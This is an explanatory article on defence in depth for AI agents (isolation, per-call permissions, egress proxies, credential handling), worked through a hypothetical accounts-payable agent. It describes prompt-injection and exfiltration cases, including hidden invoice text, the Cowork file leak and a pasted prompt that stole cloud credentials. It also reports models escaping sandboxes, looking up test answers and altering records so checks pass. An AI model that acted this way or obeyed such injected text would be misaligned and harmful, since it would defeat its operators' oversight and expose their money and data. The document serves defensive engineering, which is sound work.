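# Layered security for AI agents: isolation, permissions, escalation, memory zones, logging and anomaly detection

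## What agents are and why they need several safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software, search records and handle routine office work. An agent that misreads a document can pay the wrong person or send a customer list to a stranger, while a chatbot making the same mistake would only write a wrong paragraph. Layered security protects an agent with several safeguards that work and fail in different ways, so that one failure need not cause a loss. The six layers covered here are isolated execution, permission checks on each tool call, escalation of sensitive actions to a reviewer, memory divided by sensitivity, a log of every action, and detection of abnormal behaviour.

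### How an agent works

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six components of an agent: the model, a planning module, memory, tools, an interface to other agents, and the runtime that connects them to the world. For most security purposes, it is enough to divide an agent into the model and the harness, which is the ordinary code around the model that assembles its prompt, runs its tool calls, and reads and writes its memory.

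The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the user's task, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant stored notes. The model reads the prompt and produces text. Sometimes that text contains a tool call, a structured request for an action, such as fetching order 4471 from a database. The harness then runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

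The model can affect the world only through the harness, where ordinary code can inspect, change or refuse its requests. Most of the safeguards depend on this.

Agents are vulnerable through their inputs because instructions, documents and tool results all reach the model as one stream of text. Chu notes that harnesses typically add tool results "without explicit trust marking". An agent should give the outside environment less authority than the developer, the operator or the user, but agents often treat a retrieved web page as authoritative. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault as a failure to separate directives from data. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this fault by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them.

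### An accounts-payable agent

Take a mid-sized company that hands part of its accounts-payable work to an agent. The agent reads the mailbox to which suppliers send invoices, picks out the amount and order number, finds the matching purchase order and drafts a payment. It also remembers each supplier's bank account, contacts and usual terms. Suppose, to begin with, that nobody has added any safeguards and that its drafts go out automatically in the next day's payment run. The agent can then reach the following:

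- The mailbox. Whoever controls the agent can read the company's correspondence about prices and disputes, and can write to suppliers in the company's name.
- The order database. Reading it gives away what the company buys and at what price. Writing to it allows a false invoice to match a false order.
- The payment system. Here the loss is money, and the company may not get it back once the bank has settled the transfer.
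- The stored supplier details. One altered account number diverts every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices, which may take until the supplier complains.
- The credentials for all of these. A thief who copies them no longer needs the agent, and can act from another machine where none of the agent's safeguards apply.

Together these make up the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has.

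### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. All three apply to the accounts-payable agent.

A user may be careless or dishonest. For example, a clerk might tell the agent at the end of the quarter to stop checking invoices against orders because the queue is too long, and a duplicate invoice goes through. A clerk colluding with a supplier might give the same instruction.

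A model can misbehave even when nobody gives it a bad instruction. For example, an agent asked to clear a queue of invoices might find one that exceeds its order by a small freight charge, and edit the order so that the numbers agree. This clears the queue but defeats the purpose of checking invoices against orders. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company argues that better models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. If that is right, builders can't wait for the next model to remove the problem.

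The agent's job includes reading e-mail from strangers, so outside attackers can send it a message. An attacker could, for example, send an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to update its records without replying. Attackers can also exploit a flaw in the harness's code, as they would with any other software.

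These categories differ in who is at fault, but the harmful tool call may look the same in all of them. A limit on payments to new accounts works whether the request was caused by a dishonest clerk, a model that exceeded its instructions or a forged invoice, while a filter that searches e-mail for hidden instructions helps only against the forged invoice.

### Two kinds of control, two parts of risk

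That limit and that filter also differ in reliability. A deterministic control is a rule that code enforces, such as refusing any payment to an account that is not on file. It gives the same result for the same request, whatever the model outputs. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier or the model's own training, works most of the time but misses some cases.

Code around a model can make certain outcomes impossible, but the result still depends on the model among the outcomes the code allows. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* therefore slightly overstates what the application does when it credits it with turning probabilistic behaviour into deterministic outcomes. For example, an invoice for a believable sum, from a real supplier and against a real order, passes every rule about amounts and accounts even if the supplier never delivered the goods.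 Deterministic rules can also be wrong, and a wrong rule produces the same error every time. Probabilistic controls are useful because they can catch oddities that nobody wrote a rule for.

Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and classifiers mostly reduce the likelihood. Anthropic notes that the potential damage, or "blast radius", grows as companies give agents more access and as models become more capable. In April 2026, the company held back its Claude Mythos Preview model because it judged the blast radius too high.

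Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the accounts-payable agent, which can send out £200,000 in one payment run. The expected loss is £10,000. Halving the chance of a takeover reduces that to £5,000. Capping each run's total payments to new accounts at £2,000 cuts the expected loss from theft through such payments to £100. It also rules out losing £200,000 that way, which the finance director probably cares about more.

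### Why resistance to injection is not enough

The best models now resist prompt injection very well. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. For Opus 4.5, only a few model generations earlier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 63% after 100 attempts, also on a Gray Swan benchmark, though the two tests may not be identical.

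Three sources give later results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's comparison on a benchmark of indirect injection, where the injected instructions are in material the agent reads. VentureBeat reports Opus 4.8's results in a coding environment. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers Gray Swan's public tracker, the most recent of these sources.

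| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100, adaptive | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03%; 2.09% with added safeguards | – | VentureBeat |
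| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | – | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

An accounts-payable agent needs limits even at the best of these rates, because attackers can send many e-mails at almost no cost. If each message has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sends one to each of 1,000 companies can expect about one success. On the Opus 4.7 figures, an attacker who sends 100 reworked messages to a single company has roughly a one-in-eighteen chance of succeeding. Adapting is harder for a real attacker than on a benchmark, because he often cannot see how the agent reacted, but he can rehearse on his own copy of the same agent.

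Averages also hide weak spots. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, probably because attacks nearly always failed in some test situations but succeeded easily in others. A patient attacker will look for the situations where attacks succeed easily.

A rate from one setting also doesn't carry over to another. Opus 4.8 appears twice in the table, and its single-attempt rate is about fourteen times higher in the coding test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what such an agent will meet, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. None of these tests used supplier invoices. Zorz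 (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of test attacks can be the same attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The strongest evidence against relying on the model, though, comes from an attack that used no hidden text. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into the company's coding agent. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so training the model to follow its user and distrust everyone else gave no protection. A block on outgoing connections would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the instruction.

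### The older principles

Security engineers faced a similar problem half a century ago, when organisations began to share one computer among people who did not trust each other. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a user with legitimate access to a US Air Force machine who writes hostile programs. An agent is much like that user, because it holds valid credentials, it can often run code it has written, and a stranger's text may steer it. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference to data or programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He rejected one commercial operating system partly because nobody could fully check its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

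A language model fails Anderson's test as a guard over its own actions because nobody can test it exhaustively and the text it reads can change its decisions. Permission decisions therefore belong in a policy engine, which is code outside the model that allows, denies or escalates each tool call.

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, four of which matter most for agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program runs with only the rights its job requires. The accounts-payable agent needs to read purchase orders but not edit them. If the builder removes its right to edit, the agent can't "fix" a failed match by changing the order.

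The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a builder forgets to permit something legitimate, the agent stops working and someone complains within the day. If the builder instead lists forbidden actions and forgets one, nobody notices the omission because the agent still works.

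Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a supplier's account is approved on Monday and the account number then changes, that approval should not cover Friday's payment. Separation of privilege means that two separate parties must authorize an action, so deceiving one of them is not enough. A change of bank details might need both the agent's request and a clerk's call to the supplier, on a number that was on file before the request arrived. Two copies of the same model reading the same forged email would offer less protection, since an email that fools one may well fool the other.

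In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become common practice, but complete mediation had not. Complete mediation looks more attainable for agents because the harness already handles every tool call. But if a tool runs arbitrary commands, a single approved call can set off many actions that the policy engine never examines. Such commands must therefore run inside a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network destinations a program can reach.

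Defence in depth is the practice of combining safeguards because each will sometimes fail. Chu argues for it formally, by proving that a defence that reads only one kind of input cannot detect an attack whose payload lies wholly in another. The proof's conclusion is almost the same as its assumption, and real attacks often leave traces in several places. Still, it is useful for builders to check what information each safeguard receives. An e-mail filter, for example, receives no information about a supplier record that someone altered last month.

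Some safeguards, such as logs and alerts, do not stop harmful actions by themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted systems that only record a compromise, because a clever attacker can erase the record. The same doubt applies to logs and alerts for agents, but they can reveal a harmful action that every rule allowed.

| Safeguard | What it prevents, limits or reveals | For the accounts-payable agent |
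|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Prevents code the agent runs from reaching files and addresses outside the sandbox; limits damage to what the sandbox holds | A script hidden in an attachment cannot send files to an unknown server |
| Permission checks | Prevent tool calls that the rules forbid; limit the size and destination of those they allow | The policy engine refuses a payment to an account that is not on file |
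| Escalation | Prevents a sensitive action when the reviewer refuses it | A change of bank details waits until a clerk has called the supplier |
| Memory zones | Limit what untrusted text can alter and what each task can read | Text from an e-mail cannot overwrite a verified account number |
| Action log | Reveals afterwards what the agent did and on what basis | An auditor can trace a payment back to the message that prompted it |
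| Anomaly detection | Reveals departures from the agent's normal behaviour; limits further loss if the response is quick | An alert fires when the agent changes five suppliers' details in an hour |

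## Isolating the agent's execution

The accounts-payable agent has to open files from strangers. Most are PDFs, but occasionally a supplier sends a spreadsheet in an odd layout, and the agent writes a short script to extract the figures. A malicious PDF can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, and a script can do anything that the user account running it is permitted to do.

A tool call that looks routine, such as installing a software library, may run whatever code the library's author put in it. NVIDIA's red team therefore argues in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that limits on the agent belong in the operating system, where they cover every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly.

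### Choosing a boundary

Programs read files and open network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* puts the Linux kernel at about 40 million lines of code, and a hostile program can probe it for flaws through any system call the program is allowed to make. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the kernel on the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) the code inside can reach.

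An operating-system sandbox runs the program directly on the host, where the kernel limits it to a list of permitted files and connections. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A container hides the rest of the machine by giving the program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host and handles most system calls itself.

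A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. A program on the host, called the hypervisor, runs it. A microVM is a small virtual machine with only the few simulated devices its code needs.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What must break for code to get out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and often many readable files | The kernel, or a gap in the list of rules | Almost no delay; some tools do not work inside |
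| Container | The kernel | The kernel, or a setting that exposes the host | Somebody must build and update the container's files |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel | gVisor, then the part of the host's kernel it can reach | Slower file access; some programs fail |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the hypervisor | The hypervisor | A fraction of a second to start; the host must support virtualisation |
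| Full virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | The hypervisor, which has more simulated devices to attack | Slower start, more memory, a whole operating system to maintain |

These delays are short compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Reading files took 20–40% longer, but the agents rarely had to wait for files. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. For 300 invoices a day, starting a new microVM for each would add about 38 seconds in total, plus the time to load the software inside.

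Speed matters more for an agent that runs thousands of very short scripts. *Sandlock* (2026) argues for a light operating-system sandbox in this case, because setting up a container or microVM can take disproportionately long for a script that runs in 50 milliseconds.

The table is ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest. NVIDIA prefers virtual machines to gVisor because they keep the host's kernel out of reach. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its safety depends on the quality of its hypervisor and simulated devices. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares. For code from strangers, a microVM seems the better choice because it adds so little delay.

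Careless settings can undo any of these boundaries. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models could escape misconfigured containers. Those models did not solve the cases that required a kernel flaw, but builders shouldn't rely on that limit, because OpenAI's agents have since escaped a sandbox through what Prasakis describes as a chain of vulnerabilities.

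*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a tightly restricted container. Its system files are read-only, it has none of the kernel's special privileges and no way to gain them, and it can run at most 200 processes, with fixed limits on memory and processor time. Even so, the project uses containers only for work that needs the graphics processor and runs everything else in virtual machines.

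A builder can also put one boundary inside another, which the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers in *Sandboxing and AI*, with monitoring throughout. The inner boundary needs checking because nesting can weaken it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the company's sandbox for shell commands can run inside a container without extra privileges only in a special mode that is considerably weaker.

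### What runs outside, and what happens when the sandbox fails

An isolation boundary protects the host only from what runs inside it. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers shell commands. The agent's own file tools, the small servers that connect the agent to other software, and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments) all run outside it. Anthropic says this sandbox alone is therefore not enough for unattended work, and recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a wider sandbox.

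In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited the 80 respondents through his own contacts and his university, so the figure is only weak evidence of how common sandboxing is.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also ask to retry it outside. These defaults suit a developer who would rather keep working than fix a missing component, but they are the opposite of fail-safe. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox and can turn off the retry. A company agent should have both settings from the first day.

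### Files

Code in a sandbox needs some files from outside, so the builder mounts a folder, making it visible inside the sandbox. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers three mount modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. A builder can also give the code a scratch folder that exists only in memory and disappears when the run ends. Another option is an overlay, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer until somebody applies or discards them. The accounts-payable agent only needs to read the attached invoice, so read-only is the right mode.

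Symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, can defeat checks on file paths. Suppose the rules allow access to anything under the invoices folder, and a link in that folder named march.pdf points to the payroll records. A harness that checks the link's name before following it will open the payroll records. It must first find out where the link leads and then check that location. Anthropic lists this among the problems it encountered while building Cowork.

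Trusted programs act on some files that look like data. A shell start-up file, for example, runs whenever its owner opens a terminal, and an agent's own settings may define hooks or name extra tools. An agent that can edit such a file can make a trusted program run its commands later, outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says that the agent must never write to these files, even with a user's approval, and that a person must make any changes directly.

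Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to a long list of files that would be dangerous for an agent to change, and users can't exempt any of them without turning off file isolation altogether. A list like this can have gaps. On Linux, the version of the sandbox that wraps the whole program builds its list once, at launch, so it doesn't cover a project that the agent creates later in the session. Anthropic advises users to review whatever an unattended session created. An office agent can avoid most of this problem if it can write only to a single output folder and no program ever runs anything from that folder, because the builder then doesn't need a complete list of dangerous files.

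Builders often restrict which files an agent can write but forget to restrict which ones it can read. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including the folders that usually hold cloud credentials and login keys. Anthropic suggests that users list those folders as forbidden.

### The network

The safest rule for egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, is to block every destination except the few the task needs. To enforce it, the builder limits the sandbox's network access to a channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist and forwards permitted requests. On Linux, a program in Claude Code's sandbox that doesn't use the proxy can't connect.

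Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read only the name of the site a program requests. Anthropic's documentation warns that code may be able to name an approved site and reach another one behind it. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can prevent this and can also check which function of a site the program is calling. However, the builder then has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox and protect a machine that handles all the traffic in plain text.

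A program can also leak data through domain name lookups by hiding it in the name it asks to look up. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated servers. Approved names also carry a risk, because they may resolve to an address on the host itself or to the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to such local addresses, but it still connects to approved names on a company's private network.

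File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent under an attacker's control can send out any key it can read unless its network access is limited. It can get around network limits if it is free to alter a program or setting that has network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives these reasons for always having both.

In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's test attackers report that strict egress rules, where they held, kept them from connecting directly to the agent's machine. They had to work through the conversation with the agent instead, which was slower and less reliable, partly because the agent would begin to refuse and they had to start again. The attacks did not stop, and NVIDIA gives no figures.

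### Credentials and disposal

The same attackers sometimes got credentials out even when the network was closed, by persuading the agent to look up its own keys and print them in the chat. Egress rules can't protect a secret that the model can read and repeat, so the secret has to stay outside the sandbox.

A proxy can also keep keys away from the agent. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding the request. Some tools won't start without a key, so Claude Code can give them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key only on requests to approved sites. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its online coding agent. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy, and the proxy checks that the agent is saving code to the permitted branch before attaching the real key.

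This prevents theft but not misuse, because an agent that can't see the payment system's key can still ask the proxy to send a payment. The key should therefore have as few permissions as possible and expire soon.

A sandbox also accumulates downloaded libraries, old scripts and other customers' documents over time. NVIDIA recommends destroying it after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. If the accounts-payable agent gets a new sandbox for each invoice, a malicious file from one supplier can't tamper with the next supplier's invoice. Any result worth keeping has to be moved out before the sandbox is destroyed, preferably through a restricted channel. In *Steerability via constraints*, the agent can't push its code to the user's machine, and the user fetches it by hand at the end of the day.

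### Anthropic's three designs

Companies rarely describe their sandboxes in detail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, complains that this makes it hard to know how far to trust the sandboxes, but praises Anthropic's May 2026 account as an exception. That account describes three products, each with a different boundary.

The chat service, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. This doesn't put the user's computer at risk, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. The agent can do little in this setup because it has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's files.

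Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, with access to their files. At launch it could read freely but asked before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon began to approve requests without looking, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that lets the agent write within its workspace and blocks the network by default. The agent no longer has to ask before acting within those limits. Permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

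The 84% is a reduction in permission prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users caught before and after. Fewer prompts still improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully. Someone who used to see 100 prompts now sees 16, mostly for actions that cross the boundary.

Cowork runs on the user's computer too, but its users are office workers, who can't be expected to tell a harmless shell command from one that deletes their files. Anthropic therefore gave it a full virtual machine and a fixed boundary. The agent can access the folder the user selected and its own settings folder, and credentials stay in the host's password store.

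The choice between Claude Code's approach and Cowork's depended on whether the user could judge a command. A developer can often spot a mistake in a shell command that deletes every temporary file below a folder, so asking for approval has some value. If the user can't read the command, asking mostly shifts the blame to them. The clerks who work with the accounts-payable agent are in the same position as Cowork's users, so nobody should ask them to approve exceptions to the agent's sandbox.

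In Cowork's first version, the whole harness ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive prompt injection nor a tired user's approval could lead to one. However, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, which the company says reduced security only slightly because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved out the local servers that connect Cowork to other programs on the computer. These servers now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators must decide which ones to trust.

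### How those designs failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a stranger's project included a settings file that defined a hook. When a developer downloaded the project to review it and started Claude Code, the hook ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads such settings. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation covers start-up as well as normal operation. The accounts-payable harness should never load settings from a folder that suppliers' files can reach.

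In the phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only an environment that hid the credentials folder or blocked the upload could have helped.

The sandbox's settings have to be strict for isolation to work. Claude Code's sandbox leaves credential files readable by default, and it normally requires the user's approval before contacting a new site. An employee who has just pasted in a prompt to help a colleague might well approve the request. A strict allowlist blocks unknown sites automatically, so it doesn't rely on the employee's decision.

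The most instructive failure is Cowork's, because the sandbox worked as designed. In January 2026, two days after the product's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a document with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker. The security company reports that no step required the user's approval. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function and which also stores files. The hidden instructions contained the attacker's key to that service, so the files went to the attacker's account, and the proxy let them through because the destination was approved.

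PromptArmor adds that another researcher had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. Anthropic later fixed the weakness in Cowork by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Builders who can place such a check outside the sandbox should do so, since code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable a check inside it.

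An allowlist entry therefore gives the agent access to every function that any account can reach at that destination. For each entry, a builder should ask what a stranger could receive through it. For instance, if the accounts-payable agent may contact the company's mail server without further limits, it can e-mail the supplier price list to anyone.

Anthropic also reports that standard components, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up, while the parts it wrote itself failed. This is one company's count of its own incidents, and new code that attackers had barely tested was always likely to do worse. The pattern is still a good reason to use established software for the isolation boundary and to focus review on whatever connects to it.

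### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's test attackers sorted their advice, published in January 2026, into three controls they consider mandatory and six they recommend.

| Control | Status | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Mandatory | Data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Planting code that other programs will run |
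| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Adding hooks or tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Searching the machine for secrets |
| Sandbox the whole application and everything it starts | Recommended | Getting out through helper programs |
| Use virtualisation to separate the kernels | Recommended | Taking over the host through a kernel flaw |
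| Ask again each time an action would break isolation | Recommended | Reusing an old approval for a new attack |
| Supply only the secrets that the task needs | Recommended | Stealing unrelated credentials |
| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Finding leftovers from earlier work |

NVIDIA's default is to refuse actions that no list mentions unless the user approves the particular case. It also wants company-wide bans on the most sensitive files, which no user can lift.

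NVIDIA's advice on repeated approval conflicts with Anthropic's practice. When a Claude Code user approves a new site, the approval lasts for the rest of the session, and the user can make it permanent. NVIDIA's rule is safer against an attacker who waits for a legitimate approval, but it produces more prompts, and people pay less attention to prompts they see often. An agent that processes a queue of invoices can avoid the choice, because its destinations are known in advance.

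Protecting secrets probably deserves a higher rank than the January list gives it. In its later post, NVIDIA counts readable secrets among the four failures it saw repeatedly in half a year of testing. The others were open network access, tools that can run any code, and agents that anyone on the company network could talk to. NVIDIA's first priority is now controlling who may use the agent. That is sensible, since a sandbox doesn't stop a colleague from getting restricted information by asking the agent.

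### A configuration for the accounts-payable agent

The configuration below uses three compartments. A worker opens attachments and runs the agent's scripts. The harness runs the agent loop and calls the model. A proxy holds every credential and is the only route to the network.

```yaml
# Illustrative notation: each product has its own syntax.

worker:                        # opens attachments, runs scripts
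  boundary: microvm            # a new one for each invoice
  if_boundary_fails: stop      # never fall back to the host
  run_as: unprivileged_user
  system_files: read-only
  limits: {cpus: 1, memory_mb: 1024, processes: 50, seconds: 60}
  mounts:
    - {path: /in, contents: this_invoice, mode: read-only}
    - {path: /out, contents: empty, mode: read-write, max_mb: 1}
  network: none
  credentials: none
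  after_task: destroy

harness:                       # runs the loop
  boundary: container_with_gvisor
  if_boundary_fails: stop
  code_and_settings: read-only
  may_contact: [proxy, worker_launcher]
  credentials: none

proxy:                         # runs on a separate machine
  accept_from: harness
  unknown_destination: refuse  # without asking anyone
  credentials_in_request: discard
  routes:
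    - {host: model-api.example, allow: [POST /messages], attach: model_key}
    - {host: mail.internal, allow: [GET /invoices/*], attach: mail_reader}
    - {host: orders.internal, allow: [GET /orders/*], attach: order_reader}
    - {host: suppliers.internal, allow: [GET /records/*], attach: record_reader}
    - {host: payments.internal, allow: [POST /drafts], attach: draft_writer}
```

The worker gets the strongest boundary because it handles whatever strangers send. If the company already uses Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, it doesn't have to build that boundary itself. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) names gVisor and Kata Containers as mature options for Kubernetes. Kata Containers runs each workload in a small virtual machine.

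If a supplier's PDF exploits a flaw in the program that reads it and takes over the worker, the attacker's code can access only the invoice the attacker wrote and an empty folder. It has no network access or keys, and it can run for only 60 seconds. Unless it breaks out of the microVM, the worst it can do is write a false result. The harness must therefore treat that result as untrusted, like the e-mail itself, and accept only the fields it expects, such as an amount, an order number and an account number, each in the right format.

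The harness can't create microVMs itself, so it passes the attachment to a launcher, a small service that can start only this kind of worker. Giving the harness control of the host's container system would take less work, but Anthropic warns that such access effectively exposes the whole host.

The proxy restricts which functions the agent can use as well as which destinations it can reach, because Cowork's leak showed that restricting destinations alone isn't enough. The agent can send messages to the model but can't upload files to the model provider's storage. If an injected instruction supplies an attacker's key, the proxy discards it and attaches the company's own. The mail route is read-only, so the agent can't send email, and the order route is also read-only. The proxy has to see requests unencrypted to enforce rules this specific.

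Before the agent goes live, the builder should try the forbidden actions from inside each compartment, because a misspelt setting may produce no error. For example, the builder should try to reach an outside address from the worker and change a settings file from the harness.

A forged invoice can still do harm without breaking any of these limits. If the agent accepts the invoice and drafts a payment to a thief's account, it sends the draft over a connection the builder allowed, to the right host and with the right key, so the proxy can't distinguish it from any other draft.

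## Setting permissions for each tool call

The policy engine checks every tool call. It needs the supplier's bank account details that the company has on file to tell a payment for a forged invoice from a genuine one.

### The permission function

A builder can define the check as a function with six inputs and three possible results:

```text
decide(person, agent, tool, arguments, labels, state) -> allow | deny | escalate
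```

- The person is whoever answers for the task. This may be the clerk who started the run or, for a scheduled run, the finance manager who owns the agent.
- The agent is the particular program making the call, since a company may run several with different rights.
- The tool and its arguments are what the model has asked for, such as `draft_payment` with an account number and an amount.
- The labels show where the arguments and any stored records came from, and how far to trust them.
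- The state is whatever else the rules depend on, such as which invoices already have a draft payment.

"Allow" runs the call, "deny" returns a refusal to the model, and "escalate" holds the call until a reviewer decides.

The model supplies only the tool and the arguments. The other inputs must come from the harness or the company's own databases, because an attacker who controls the model could otherwise make it report a false identity or a false running total. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies the same condition to the rules, so no spending limit or list of approved accounts may come from a model's output, even indirectly or while the builder is setting up the system. An injected instruction can then change the account the model proposes, but not the list the engine checks it against.

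Overlapping calls can bypass a limit. If the agent works on two invoices at once, each draft may be under the limit even though together they exceed it. The engine should therefore reserve the amount when it allows a call.

For the accounts-payable agent, the engine should run on the proxy's machine. The harness holds no credentials, so even a compromised harness can't reach the payment system without passing the check. Speed is rarely an obstacle. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports a median of 22 microseconds for code that checked and recorded an action without calling a model.

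### Instructions without controls

Although an instruction such as "never pay an account that isn't on file" is easier to write than a permission rule, it works only while it stays in the prompt and the model follows it. A good model will usually comply, but harnesses often summarise long conversations to save space. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints.

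Developers rely heavily on such instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, the plain-text instructions that Claude Code reads. A search for words such as "must" and "never" found 4,661 candidate passages, and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

Between 84% and 96% of the security rules had no matching control built into Claude Code. Yan prefers the higher figure, which is based on counting a control as a match only if it covers the whole rule, including any condition. For example, a permission rule can block the command that publishes a software package, but it can't enforce "publish only when cutting a release" because it can't check whether a release is under way. No built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets" either, because none reads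 the contents of a commit.

Some rules without a matching control may still have been enforced, because Yan counted only controls that a developer can switch on without writing code, and a team may have added its own checks elsewhere. The files came mostly from new and little-known projects, and the keyword search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in them. In a second collection of files, the language model found a matching control for 25% of the rules, compared with 17% in the first.

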